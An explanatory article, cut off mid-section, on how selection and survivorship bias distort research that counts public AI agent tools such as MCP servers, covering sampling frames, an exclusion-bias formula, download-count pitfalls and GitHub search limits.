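# Selection and survivorship bias in studies of open-source AI agent tools

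## What agent tools are and how a sample can mislead

Selection bias is error caused by differences between the cases in a sample and those outside it. Survivorship bias is selection bias that occurs because researchers can observe only what lasted or still works. Both affect a young area of artificial intelligence (AI) research. Researchers in this area collect public code that connects AI agents to files, browsers, payment systems and other software, and use it to estimate what agents can do and how risky that is. Nobody has a complete list of such code. Researchers search only some directories, drop projects that look unpopular or broken, and measure what remains. Any of these choices can change the estimate, sometimes by more than the effect being studied.

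### Agents, tools and servers

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) that can take several steps towards a goal with little supervision. The model alone only produces text, so it needs agent tools to do anything more. These are functions it can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. For example, a chatbot without tools can suggest a good time for a dentist's appointment, but with one tool that reads a calendar and another that creates events, it can find a free hour and add the appointment.

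Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard on 25 November 2024. Developers used to write a new connection for each outside service, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gives this burden as the reason for a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through the protocol. A host application is an AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, that connects to MCP servers and calls their tools.

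The documentation of the Model Context Protocol describes how a host application and a server communicate. With a calendar server, the host application first requests the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs, such as a title, a date and a start time. The host application passes this list to the language model. When the user asks for an appointment on Thursday, the model outputs the name of the right tool with the inputs filled in, and the host application sends that call to the server. The server creates the event and returns a result, which the model receives before it writes its answer. The server can run on the user's own computer or on the calendar company's machines. People usually download a local server from a public source, whereas a remote server may leave no public trace.

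Few developers write all this from scratch. A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code that handles the protocol's messages. An agent framework, such as LangChain, is a library that supplies more of the agent itself, including the repeated calls to the model, the memory and the handling of tools. The name of an SDK or framework appears somewhere in the code of programs that use it, so researchers can search for that name to look for agent integrations. An agent integration is any code or configuration that connects an agent to outside software, on the server side or the application side, so the term covers more than servers.

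The code usually sits on the hosting site GitHub in a repository, which is a project folder with its history of changes. GitHub users can star a repository, which is roughly like bookmarking it publicly, and researchers often use the number of stars to measure popularity. Developers also list their work in registries. Some are package indexes, which let people install software by name (PyPI for Python, NPM for JavaScript), and others are directories of MCP servers, such as Smithery.

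### Why researchers count tools

An agent's tools determine what it can change in the world. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of actions an agent can take its action space and argues that it shapes every kind of risk from agents. Even if training leaves a model with a tendency to misbehave, an agent with only reasoning tools can at worst deceive its user, while one that can also edit a database or send cryptocurrency can do irreversible damage. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and found that action tools, which directly modify something, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, with downloads as a proxy for use.

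Public code can also provide early signs of tools that AI companies will later offer. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

Researchers also count public tools because they mostly can't see actual use, which they would rather measure. MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level in August 2026, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which has housed the protocol since December 2025. OpenAI can count such calls in its own systems, but outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to release. Download counts are public. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's SDKs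 in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year before. But a download is an installation, often by an automated process on a fresh machine, and one installation may lead to thousands of tool calls or to none. Stein notes that package downloads also miss private copies, cached installations, remote servers and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. The calendar tool that most people would encounter is therefore the least likely to appear in download counts.

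### Populations, frames and survivors

In survey statistics, the target population is everything a study's conclusion is about, for example all MCP servers in use in 2026. The sampling frame is the list or search result from which researchers can draw their sample, for example the GitHub repositories whose description contains the words "mcp server". Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, define representativeness as the degree to which a sample's properties of interest resemble those of the population. They stress that it applies to each property separately, so a sample can resemble the population in one respect and differ greatly from it in another.

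Researchers must also choose a unit of analysis, which could be repositories, servers, tools, installations, configuration entries or tool calls. This choice can change the result. In Stein's data, action tools make up 36% of published tools but about 65% of downloads. The first figure is the relevant one for studying what developers build, and the second for what people install.

In a famous Second World War story about survivorship bias, the American military sees that returning bombers have most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and plans to put armour there. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes with holes in their engines did not come home. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked the story against the record and found very little evidence for its most dramatic parts. Wald left eight memoranda from about 1943. They contain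 no advice to the military, and only one deals with the different parts of a plane. In a postscript, though, Casselman quotes a later note by Wald's wartime colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. The problem was therefore real and Wald did work on it, though the scene in which he corrects the military may be invented.

Wald's memorandum, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), uses invented data in which 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits among them, including 78 on the fuselage and 39 on the engines. On these figures, a plane survives a single hit with probability 0.85. The engines take up 26.9% of the plane's surface, so about that share of all hits should land on them, but they account for only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. The probability of surviving an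 engine hit is therefore 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85, or 0.61, which means that one engine hit downs the plane 39% of the time. For the fuselage, which has twice as many hits on the returning planes, the same calculation gives 5%.

The calculation depends on the surface areas, which do not come from the damage reports. Wald shows why it needs information from outside those reports. If a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first, the enemy may never hit the second, or every hit there may be fatal. No amount of data on returning planes can distinguish between these possibilities. Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars.

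Software repositories can disappear before researchers study them. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, selected 5,807 GitHub repositories from an existing dataset and could download and analyse 5,435. The other 372 were unavailable because their owners had renamed, deleted or archived them. The researchers knew how many were missing because they started from a list that predated the losses, but someone who searches GitHub today won't see that a deleted repository existed.

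### The exclusion formula

One short formula covers most of the errors in this field. Take *N* candidates that all belong to the target population, and suppose researchers want the share that has some property, say the ability to make payments. They keep a share *r* of the candidates and drop the rest. Among the kept candidates the property occurs at rate *k*, and among the dropped ones at rate *d*. The kept group then holds *rkN* candidates with the property and the dropped group holds (1 − *r*)*dN*. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives

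true rate = *rk* + (1 − *r*)*d*

The researchers, who see only the kept group, report *k*. Their bias is the reported rate minus the true one:

bias = *k* − *rk* − (1 − *r*)*d* = (1 − *r*)(*k* − *d*)

Suppose there are 1,000 servers and a filter keeps 400 of them. Of those kept, 80 (20%) can make payments, compared with 210 (35%) of the 600 dropped. The true rate is 290 in 1,000, or 29%, but the researchers report 20%. The formula gives the same error, 0.6 × (20 − 35) = −9 percentage points.

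The bias is the product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The first factor is zero only if researchers drop no candidates. The second is zero when the kept and dropped candidates have the property equally often, and then a filter causes no bias even if it removes 95% of the candidates. The rates must be equal for the specific property that researchers measure. A filter that keeps only servers with English descriptions might barely change the share that can delete files but badly distort the share that connects to Chinese payment services.

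Díaz and colleagues provide a real example in which the two groups differ widely. They searched for files and other traces of practices that teams use to guide and check coding agents, such as written rules for the agent. Their population was 116,211 repositories in which agents had proposed code changes. Among the 2,807 most visible repositories, those with more than 100 stars, 65.3% showed at least one such practice, compared with an estimated 21.7% of the whole population. Here *r* is 2.4%, and the formula puts *d* at about 20.6%. A study that generalized from only the popular repositories would have overestimated the overall rate by almost 44 percentage points. Díaz and colleagues could measure this gap because they also sampled 3,000 of the less popular repositories.

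The bias does not depend on the sample size, *N*. Collecting ten times as many servers through the same filter leaves the error at 9 points. As Baltes and Ralph put it, "no sample size can overcome bias in the sampling frame". Their example is a researcher who wants to describe all software projects in Brazil but has a list of only public-sector projects. Drawing more projects from that list never adds one from a private company. A larger sample can even mislead readers more, because it narrows the margin of error around a biased estimate. In the payments example, a random sample of 50 kept servers would give an estimate of around 20% with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, a range that includes the true 29%. With 5,000 servers, the margin shrinks to about 1 point and the true value lies well outside the range.

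Real studies apply several filters in a row, and their biases add up, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other. If a second filter cuts the 400 servers to 200, of which 25% can make payments, the reported rate rises from 20% to 25% and the total error shrinks from −9 to −4 percentage points. The second filter reduced the error only by luck, so the improvement is not reassuring.

### An older problem in repository mining

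Researchers who do repository mining, the study of software development through the records that projects leave online, met this problem ten years before MCP existed. Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2014), in *The promises and perils of mining GitHub*, found that most projects on GitHub were personal and inactive, and that people also used the site for free storage and for hosting web pages. The records could also mislead. In the extended version, *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub*, almost 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) did not appear as merged although developers had merged them. Researchers usually responded by keeping only popular projects, but Díaz and colleagues point out that this changes the population a study describes. When Baltes and Ralph reviewed 120 articles from four leading software engineering venues, they classed 73% of the sampling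 stages as purposive, meaning that researchers chose cases by some rule of their own, such as popularity, and only about 8% as random. For agent tools, whether an inactive personal project counts as noise depends on the research question, because a project that its owner last touched a year ago may still be a working tool with access to somebody's bank account.

A study of public agent tools goes through roughly these steps:

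1. State the question, the target population and the unit of analysis.
2. Choose the registries and searches that make up the sampling frame.
3. Decide which code patterns count as an agent integration.
4. Remove copies, and record which repositories have vanished or changed.
5. Filter by stars, downloads or recent activity.
6. Measure the property, either by static analysis (examining the code without running it) or by dynamic testing (running the software and observing what it does), which loses whatever fails to start.
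7. Correct the estimate for the exclusions where possible, and state its limits.
8. Word the claim so that it covers no more than the evidence does.

Baltes and Ralph ask researchers to consider how each step could bias the result and, where there are many steps, to draw a diagram showing how many items each one removed. A count of the candidates left after each step is called an exclusion funnel. Stein's funnel started with 73,338 potential servers and ended with 19,388 verified ones, but *r* can't be taken as the 26% that remained, because the funnel removed two kinds of items. Some were duplicates, documentation and unrelated code, which were never part of the population, so removing them caused no bias. The real exclusions were servers without any stars and servers without clearly described tools. A reader would need separate counts of the two kinds to calculate *r*.

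## Deciding what the estimate describes

Researchers need to define the target population before they can use the exclusion formula, because a filter that is harmless in one study can damage another. For example, a study of what developers build should include servers that nobody has ever installed, but a study of what people use loses nothing by leaving them out.

### Four questions about agent tools

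Researchers use public data to answer at least four questions: what tools for agents exist in public code, which ones people install, which ones they configure their applications to use, and what agents do. Each question has its own population and unit of analysis.

Counting published servers answers the first question. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 78,302 candidate server projects from five directories, six package registries and code searches. In such a count, an abandoned student project counts as much as a server that thousands of companies rely on. Download counts address the second question, though they measure installation only roughly.

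The third question is about configuration. To use an MCP server, people name it in a configuration file, which the host application reads to find the servers to connect to. Tounoussi and colleagues looked for these files in 16,165 public repositories that seemed to use MCP, and found 9,200 configuration entries. An entry is stronger evidence of use than a published server, because somebody chose that server for a particular project. But an entry may be left over from an experiment, and Tounoussi and colleagues warn that the entries measure "configured linkage, not runtime use". They could match only 5,975 entries to a server in their collection. Some of the other 3,225 may name private servers, but imperfect matching could also explain many of them.

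Host applications can also be the unit of analysis. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 of them on GitHub and found that 37.2% make the user approve a tool call before the tool runs. For example, ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must accept or cancel, whereas NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it. A tool that deletes files is more dangerous without an approval step. But 37.2% is a share of applications, and an application with ten users counts as much as one with a million, so the share of tool calls that people approve may differ.

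Researchers can answer the fourth question directly only with records of tool calls. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of coding agents that ran on GitHub's own platform, with 28.5 million tool calls in 635,886 sessions. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and shell commands (text commands to the operating system) another 37.4%. The platform itself gives agents these abilities, so MCP server downloads would not reveal their use.

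Even these logs describe a narrow population. They cover public repositories with at least 10 stars, only 2.18% of which had used the platform, and one agent, GitHub's Copilot, accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs. The categories also do not show what share of calls change something, because file operations include both viewing and editing, and a shell command can list a folder's contents or erase the folder.

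### A protocol for choosing the sample

Maj, Muroya and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in Our Stars*, propose a five-part protocol for studies of large code collections. They reviewed four published studies of GitHub projects and had to guess or reconstruct some of the parts in every one. To apply the protocol to agent tools, suppose a regulator wants to know what share of MCP servers can delete files.

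The population hypothesis is a brief statement of what the results should apply to. It can be as narrow as programs by students learning JavaScript or as broad as commercial code. The regulator might choose "all MCP servers that anyone could install from a public source on 1 November 2026". The definition includes a date because the set changes daily, and "install" excludes remote servers. "All MCP servers in use at banks" would be just as clear, but many of those are private, so researchers couldn't sample them. Maj and colleagues see the same difficulty with commercial software.

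The frame oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a project belongs to the population. For the students, it could accept any project with a single JavaScript file whose creator had never contributed code before. For the regulator, it could accept any package with code that offers at least one tool through MCP. Maj and colleagues advise basing the oracle on intrinsic attributes, meaning properties of the project's own contents and history, rather than extrinsic ones such as stars, which reflect other people's reactions. The oracle is still an approximation, so it might reject a working server written in an unusual way.

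The sampling strategy is how researchers pick projects from those the oracle accepts. If it accepts 20,000 servers, a random sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But if only 500 of the 20,000 come from established companies, the sample will contain about ten company servers, too few to describe separately. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups and drawing from each. The regulator could draw 200 company servers and 200 others, then weight the results by the true size of each group. If 60% of the company servers and 30% of the others can delete files, the correct overall estimate is 0.025 × 60% + 0.975 × 30%, or about 31%. Pooling the 400 servers without weighting would give 45%.

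The fourth part is an argument that the oracle and the sampling strategy produce a representative sample. This usually includes checking some of the oracle's decisions by hand. The regulator should check rejected packages as well as accepted ones, because checking only the accepted ones cannot find a server that the oracle missed.

The last part is a reproduction artifact, a published package of code and data. It should let others repeat the analysis exactly and change the method or the inputs. For example, another team could use the regulator's artifact to require a minimum number of stars and see how much the result changes. If a language model makes some of the decisions, the artifact must include the model's answers as well as the instructions, because the same instructions can produce different answers on another day.

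Gorostidi, Ait and colleagues (2024), in *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories*, recommend first choosing the variables that matter to the study and then building the groups from them. They also consider samples of repositories inherently robust against selection bias because researchers can access the entire population. This is true in their examples, where the population is 674,827 repositories on the AI hosting site Hugging Face and they have a database of all of them. It is not true of conclusions about tools in use, because private and remote servers are not on any list that researchers can search.

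### How Stein collected and labelled the tools

Stein's study, part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, involves almost all of these choices. The title, *How are AI agents used?*, matches the fourth question, about what agents do. The data come from published code and download counts, which are relevant to the first two questions.

Most of the final servers (16,956) came from GitHub, where Stein searched for repositories with at least one star and the words "mcp server" in the name, description, tags or README. Smithery supplied 2,437, and Stein chose it over the official MCP registry because it was about ten times larger and easy to query. As a check, Stein used two well-known lists of MCP servers. All 1,366 servers from those lists in the final data had also turned up in the GitHub search or on Smithery. This suggests that the two sources cover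 prominent servers well, but it is weak evidence about obscure servers because such lists contain few of them.

The one-star minimum removes many of those obscure servers. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched for the single term "mcp-server" with no star minimum and got 76,249 repositories.

After removing duplicates and unstarred projects, Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to determine from each README whether the project was a real server and to extract the name and description of every tool. Stein kept only servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates, with about nine tools per server.

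Reading documentation is much easier than analysing code in a dozen programming languages, but it changes what the study measures. The data omit tools that developers never mention in the README and include tools that they describe but never finish. A working server with poor documentation is left out entirely.

In the protocol's terms, the population is public MCP tools, and the oracle combines a text match, a star and a language model's reading of the README. Stein kept everything the oracle accepted, so there was no sampling.

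The model then labelled each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools gather information, for example by retrieving records from a database. Reasoning tools process information, for example by calculating statistics. Action tools do things such as run code, edit a file or make a trade. A second label, generality, applies to whole servers. A general-purpose server works in an open environment, such as the web or a computer's whole file system, while a narrow-purpose server connects to something specific, such as one company's payment service.

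To test the labels, Stein had people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning label random subsets without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on direct impact in 81% of cases and on generality in 72%. Some agreement arises by chance, so Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.7 for direct impact and only 0.3 for generality.

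The weaker label needs caution, especially because general-purpose tools are rare. If the model wrongly called 10% of narrow-purpose tools general-purpose and made no mistakes in the other direction, a true share of 4.8% would appear as 14.3%, the share Stein reports. No evidence shows that the errors were so one-sided, but one worked example in the model's instructions leans that way by giving the general-purpose label to a server whose documentation contains almost no information. The effect is probably small, since the final data did not include servers without clearly described tools.

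### Published tools and downloaded tools

Stein gives each share twice, once with every published tool counting equally and once with each tool weighted by the downloads of its server.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share weighted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (a separate label) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

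The columns differ so much because a few servers receive most of the downloads. The 13 most popular servers account for 79.3% of downloads on NPM and 42.9% on PyPI. Official servers, which registered companies publish, have 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The first column describes the output of thousands of developers, and the second mainly a small number of popular products, such as Microsoft's server for controlling a web browser.

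With such concentration, one wrong label can noticeably change the result, as Stein acknowledges. Random mistakes largely cancel out across 19,388 servers but may not among 13. Checking the top 13 on each index by hand would remove much of this uncertainty with little effort.

The two columns also cover different sets of servers. Stein could find download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, or 20%. People may run the others directly from source code or connect to them remotely. In the published counts, 11,174 of all 19,388 servers (58%) have at least one action tool. Among those with download data, 2,467 (64%) do, which leaves 56% for the rest. In the exclusion formula, *r* is 0.20, *k* is 64% and *d* is 56%, so restricting the study to servers with download data overstates the share with an action tool by about 6 percentage points. The increase from 36.0% to 64.8% is much larger,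 so it probably comes mostly from the weighting.

### What a download count includes

A package index counts a download each time it delivers a package file. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post on the company's now discontinued blog, explains that this includes downloads by automated build servers, robots that fetch every package for analysis, and mirrors, which are copies of the index on other machines. It also explains that the count usually omits repeat installs of the same version on one computer, because the computer keeps a copy of the package. npm recommends treating the numbers as rough indicators of popularity and never as numbers of users.

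Mirrors fetch each version of a package once, so frequent releases raise the count. With 30 mirrors, an unused server with 20 releases in a month would get 600 downloads. Mirrors also hide real installations, because users can install a popular package from a mirror without contacting the index. Mirrors are therefore likely to lower the counts of common packages and raise those of rare ones, according to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes download figures. If so, real installations may be even more concentrated than the figures above suggest.

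PyPI doesn't display download counts on its own pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls them "highly inaccurate" and mentions scripts that inflate them on purpose. PyPI's public download logs record which program fetched each file. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of whether signs of popularity increase downloads, excludes known bots. This helps only partly, because automated builds often use the same installer as people do. In one example from the guide, the standard installer, pip, accounts for 24.3 million of a package's 26.2 million monthly downloads (93%), but that figure doesn't show how many of those downloads involved a person.

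Stein discusses most of these limits and therefore relies on shares and trends instead of absolute numbers. This works if the miscounting affects all kinds of tools equally, since the shares are still correct even if every server's count is five times too high. But there is reason to expect unequal errors. npm notes that builds on disposable machines are an exception to the rule about saved copies, because each new machine downloads the package again. Stein's example of a typical counted download is such a case, with a developer adding the browser-control server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine.

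Suppose a browser-control server and a document-reading server each have 1,000 regular users. The browser-control users run their agents on disposable machines and each download the server 20 times a month, for a total of 20,000 downloads. The document-reading users each install their server once, on an ordinary laptop, for a total of 1,000 downloads. The browser-control server then has half of the users but 95% of that month's downloads. Nobody knows how large this effect is in the real data, but it would exaggerate the share of action tools if people run them on disposable machines more often than they do other tools.

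### When one install counts as many tools

An index records downloads of a whole server but not which of its tools people used. To estimate tool use, Stein assumes that each download represents one use of every tool on the server, so a server with 20 tools adds 20 uses per download.

A small example shows what this does. Two servers have 100 installs each. The first has 2 tools, both of which only read data. The second has 20 tools, of which 15 act and 5 read. The action share depends on the unit of analysis:

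| What researchers count | Calculation | Action share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-installs (each install times each tool) | 1,500 of 2,200 | 68% |
| Servers, averaging the share within each | (0% + 75%) / 2 | 37.5% |
| Installs of a server with any action tool | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Tool calls | unknown | 0% to 100% |

All four rows describe the same two servers. The figure in the first row is highest because one install of the second server, which is larger, weighs as much as ten of the first. The first three figures don't limit the fourth, because users of the second server might call only its 5 reading tools, or they might make thousands of action calls a day while the first server goes unused.

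Stein's results by subject area show the effect of this weighting in real data. Servers for software development and other information technology receive 90% of downloads when each download counts once, and 94% when it counts once per tool. For scientific research, the share falls from 3% to 1%. Stein reports only the per-tool figure for the action share, so readers can't tell how much higher or lower it would be if each download counted once.

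Counting the tools on the 20-tool server also requires a definition of a tool. One developer may offer separate tools for creating, moving and deleting a calendar event, while another offers a single tool that does all three. Users can do the same things with either, but the first developer adds three action tools to the total and the second adds one.

### What rose from 27% to 65%

Stein's best-known result is that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. A reader could take this to mean that developers now build mostly action tools, that people increasingly install servers with action tools, or that most agent calls now change things.

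The data don't show that developers build mostly action tools. Stein writes that action tools became more numerous, but the total number of tools grew too. Neither the main results nor the appendices give the action share of published tools over time, only the overall 36.0%. About 4,888 of the 177,436 tools existed in January 2025, and more than 172,000 came later. Action tools therefore made up between 34% (if all the early tools were action tools) and 37% (if none were) of the later ones. The share may have risen or fallen during those 13 months, but on average it was far below 65%.

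Stein does report both trends for general-purpose servers. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% while their share of published servers stayed near 21%, so people's choices changed without a similar change in the mix of servers on offer. Something similar may have happened with action tools.

The data do support the precise version of the statement about installation, which is that downloads, weighted by the number of tools on each server, moved towards servers whose documentation describes action tools. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the rise comes from changes in which servers people downloaded and can't come from existing servers adding tools. It was due mainly to servers that control a browser or a whole computer. The starting value rests on much less data than the final one, because downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February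 2026. Stein's public summary gives the starting value as 24%, and some of its other figures also differ slightly, probably because it used an earlier version of the data. The 3-point difference in the starting value hardly matters for a rise of about 40 points.

The claim about what agents do goes beyond the evidence, although the word "use" in the title and abstract suggests it. For example, an agent may use a browser-control server mostly to read web pages, but every download of the server adds all of its clicking and typing tools to the action share.

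In the body of the study, Stein describes downloads as "a proxy for ecosystem interest rather than a direct measure of runtime execution". They may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day. Stein also compared the downloads with usage figures from Smithery and found that the downloads slightly over-represented developers' tools.

Stein also cautions that the results are a lower bound on the actions available to agents, because they leave out companies' private tools. This is true of the number of tools but not of the share that act. Including private tools would lower that share from 36.0% if action tools are less common among them than among public tools, and raise it if they are more common.

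Stein recommends monitoring public tools for early, exploratory questions, then following up with surveys, interviews and usage data from AI companies. Monitoring may also be useful only for a limited time, because little can be learned about an agent's task from general-purpose tools, and agents that write their own tools as needed may never publish them.

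## Choosing the lists and searches to draw from

Once researchers have defined a population, they need a sampling frame, which is a list of its members. They have to build it from sources that other people set up for other purposes, mostly to help users find software. For agent tools, the six main kinds of lists and searches have different gaps and different sources of duplicates.

| Frame | What gets in | What stays out | Typical duplicates |
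|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub keyword search | Public repositories that contain the search words | Closed-source servers, code on other sites, projects that use other words | One repository found under several search terms |
| MCP directories | Servers that developers submit or the operator collects | Private servers and those that nobody noticed | One server in several directories |
| Official MCP registry | Servers that their developers chose to register | Private servers and developers who never registered | Several versions of one server |
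| Package indexes | Software that people can install by name | Remote servers and code that people run straight from source | One server on several indexes |
| Curated "awesome" lists | Projects that volunteers think worth listing | Most obscure projects | Projects that directories list too |
| Collections of agent skills | Files that tell an agent how to do a task | Tools that come without such a file | One file copied into many repositories |

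### Directories, registries and package indexes

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected listings from 17 directories. The smallest, run by the makers of the coding agent Cline, had 199 entries, and the largest, the Chinese site mcpmarket.cn, had 137,327. After dropping entries without a usable repository, they had 368,754 listings but only 124,267 different projects, so the average project appeared about three times. When they compared their dataset with earlier ones, they used the number of listings as its size. Mcpmarket.cn had 134,905 usable listings, more than the number of different projects across all 17 directories, so it probably lists many repositories more than once. Repeat listings aren't always mistakes, because one repository can contain several servers.

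Requiring a usable repository also affects the directories unequally. It left 94% of Glama's entries but only 28% of Smithery's. Smithery hosts servers as well as listing them, so many of its entries may have no public code. The collection therefore provides little evidence about hosted servers.

The Model Context Protocol project launched its official registry in September 2025 as a source for other directories to build on. Developers register their own servers and must prove that they own the name, for example by logging in to the matching GitHub account, according to the registry's documentation on pkg.go.dev. Abandoned weekend projects are therefore less likely to be listed. Closed-source servers may also register if the public can install or reach them, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

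Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, so counting records would overstate the number of servers more than threefold. Only 79.4% of the servers gave a usable GitHub address, and a search of GitHub would miss many of the rest. The registry had also grown very quickly, which shows that a good choice of frame can be out of date within a year. Smithery was about ten times larger than the registry when Stein chose it, but Kraishan's count is about twice the number of entries that Tang and colleagues found on Smithery.

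Keyword searches of package indexes can miss relevant tools. NPM has no category for MCP servers, so Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, searched it by keyword and kept only packages that depend on an MCP SDK. The dependency check removes unrelated packages, but it can't recover servers the search missed, such as one described only as a calendar assistant. Tounoussi and colleagues had to filter PyPI by package name, which has the same problem. They merged entries from different indexes by repository address, so a server on both NPM and Docker Hub may count twice if one of its entries lacks the address.

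Curated lists are much smaller. SkillsIndex (2026), a directory that draws partly on a list called awesome-mcp-servers, tracked 4,133 servers in February 2026. Such lists are useful for checking, as Stein did, whether a search missed well-known projects. But volunteers choose the entries for quality or interest, so the share of listed servers with some flaw or ability could differ greatly from the share among all servers.

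An agent skill is a file of instructions for a particular task, such as preparing an invoice. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) counted 3,797,117 of these files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, an average of about 13 per repository. Skills are easy to copy between projects, so the number of different skills may be far lower. Still, a study of agent integrations based only on a search for MCP servers leaves out this way of extending an agent.

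### An exhaustive search of GitHub

GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for any search, sorted by "best match" unless the user chooses another order. Chidambaram and colleagues show how to get past this limit.

They began with 24 variants of MCP terms, including "model context protocol", "mcp server", "mcp plugin" and "fastmcp". They left out "mcp" alone because it also finds projects for Mod Coder Pack, a toolkit for modifying Minecraft. They ran every search on 14 June 2026. When a search matched more than 1,000 repositories, they split it by number of stars and creation date until every part fell below that limit. For example, one search could cover only zero-star repositories created in the first week of March, and if that still matched too many, the next would cover half the week.

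Among the 76,249 matches for "mcp-server", those without stars were so numerous that Chidambaram and colleagues had to subdivide them by date 14 times before the earliest piece was small enough. All the searches together produced 325,580 results. Many repositories matched several terms, and merging them left 148,919, so each had appeared about 2.2 times on average. (Filters for activity and popularity later cut these to 33,319.)

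Downloading 325,580 search results from GitHub costs little and takes about two hours, plus some time for splitting the search. GitHub allows 30 search requests a minute, and each request can return up to 100 results.

A single search for "mcp-server" would have returned 1,000 repositories, or 1.3% of the matches. Searching all 24 terms without splitting the queries would have returned at most 24,000 results, or 16% of the 148,919 repositories if none were duplicates. The results would also not be a random sample, because sorting by stars gives the most popular projects, sorting by date gives the newest or most recently updated, and "best match" combines several factors that GitHub does not fully explain.

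In the exclusion formula, the share kept, *r*, is 0.013, so the bias is 98.7% of the difference between the kept and dropped repositories. Suppose half of the first 1,000 repositories have an action tool, compared with 35% of the others. The true rate is then 35.2%, but the researchers report 50%. They might not notice the limit, because 1,000 repositories looks like a reasonable sample size.

The exhaustive version also has gaps. It covers one hosting site and leaves out archived repositories, which their owners have marked as no longer maintained. It finds only projects that use one of the 24 terms, and many of those are not servers. Tutko, Henley and Mockus (2020), in *More Effective Software Repository Mining*, also criticize GitHub's search for letting researchers select projects by only a few attributes. They offer an alternative called World of Code, a collection of public code from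 many hosting sites in which researchers can also select by number of authors or types of file. Its updates come months apart, which matters little for a study of older software but could exclude a large part of the population of agent tools.

### How far the collections overlap

If two collections contain mostly the same servers, a finding that appears in both is weaker confirmation than it seems. The overlap can also help estimate how many servers both collections missed.

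Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, compared six directories. They report in their results section that 32.3% of projects appear in more than one directory and 5.5% in four or more, but give 41.9% and 6.9% in their introduction. They also count 8,060 different valid servers and a total of 19,346 valid entries across the six directories. If no directory listed a server twice, even the higher pair of percentages would allow at most about 16,500 entries. The real overlap is therefore larger than either pair indicates, unless the directories contain many duplicates.

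Larger collections followed. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 129,059 listings from eight directories by December 2025 and reduced them to 56,053 distinct servers. In *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), the AI company Cohere presents the Agentic Task Ecosystem, a dataset of 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers, collected from seven directories in May 2026. Cohere says the dataset includes 85% of MCPZoo's distinct servers and roughly 66,000 servers that MCPZoo lacks.

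These two figures do not quite agree. 85% of MCPZoo's 56,053 servers is about 47,600, which should leave 75,400 of Cohere's servers outside MCPZoo, not 66,000. If 66,000 is right, about 57,000 of Cohere's servers have a match in MCPZoo, which is more than MCPZoo contains. Wu and colleagues may have merged near-copies and kept one server from each group. Several of Cohere's servers could then match the same MCPZoo entry, and both figures could be correct.

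MCP-Eco, which Tounoussi and colleagues exported in June 2026, has 78,302 candidates, about a third fewer than Cohere's dataset, even though it does not rely on directories alone. It may still contain thousands of servers that no directory lists. Tounoussi and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the sources they queried and the limits of those searches, and that the counts describe the release rather than the population.

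### Estimating what both lists missed

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals that they can't see all at once. To count the fish in a lake, they catch 100, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 and find marks on 10. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, then the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the lake's population, which makes 500 fish. In general, with *n*₁ animals in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both,

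estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

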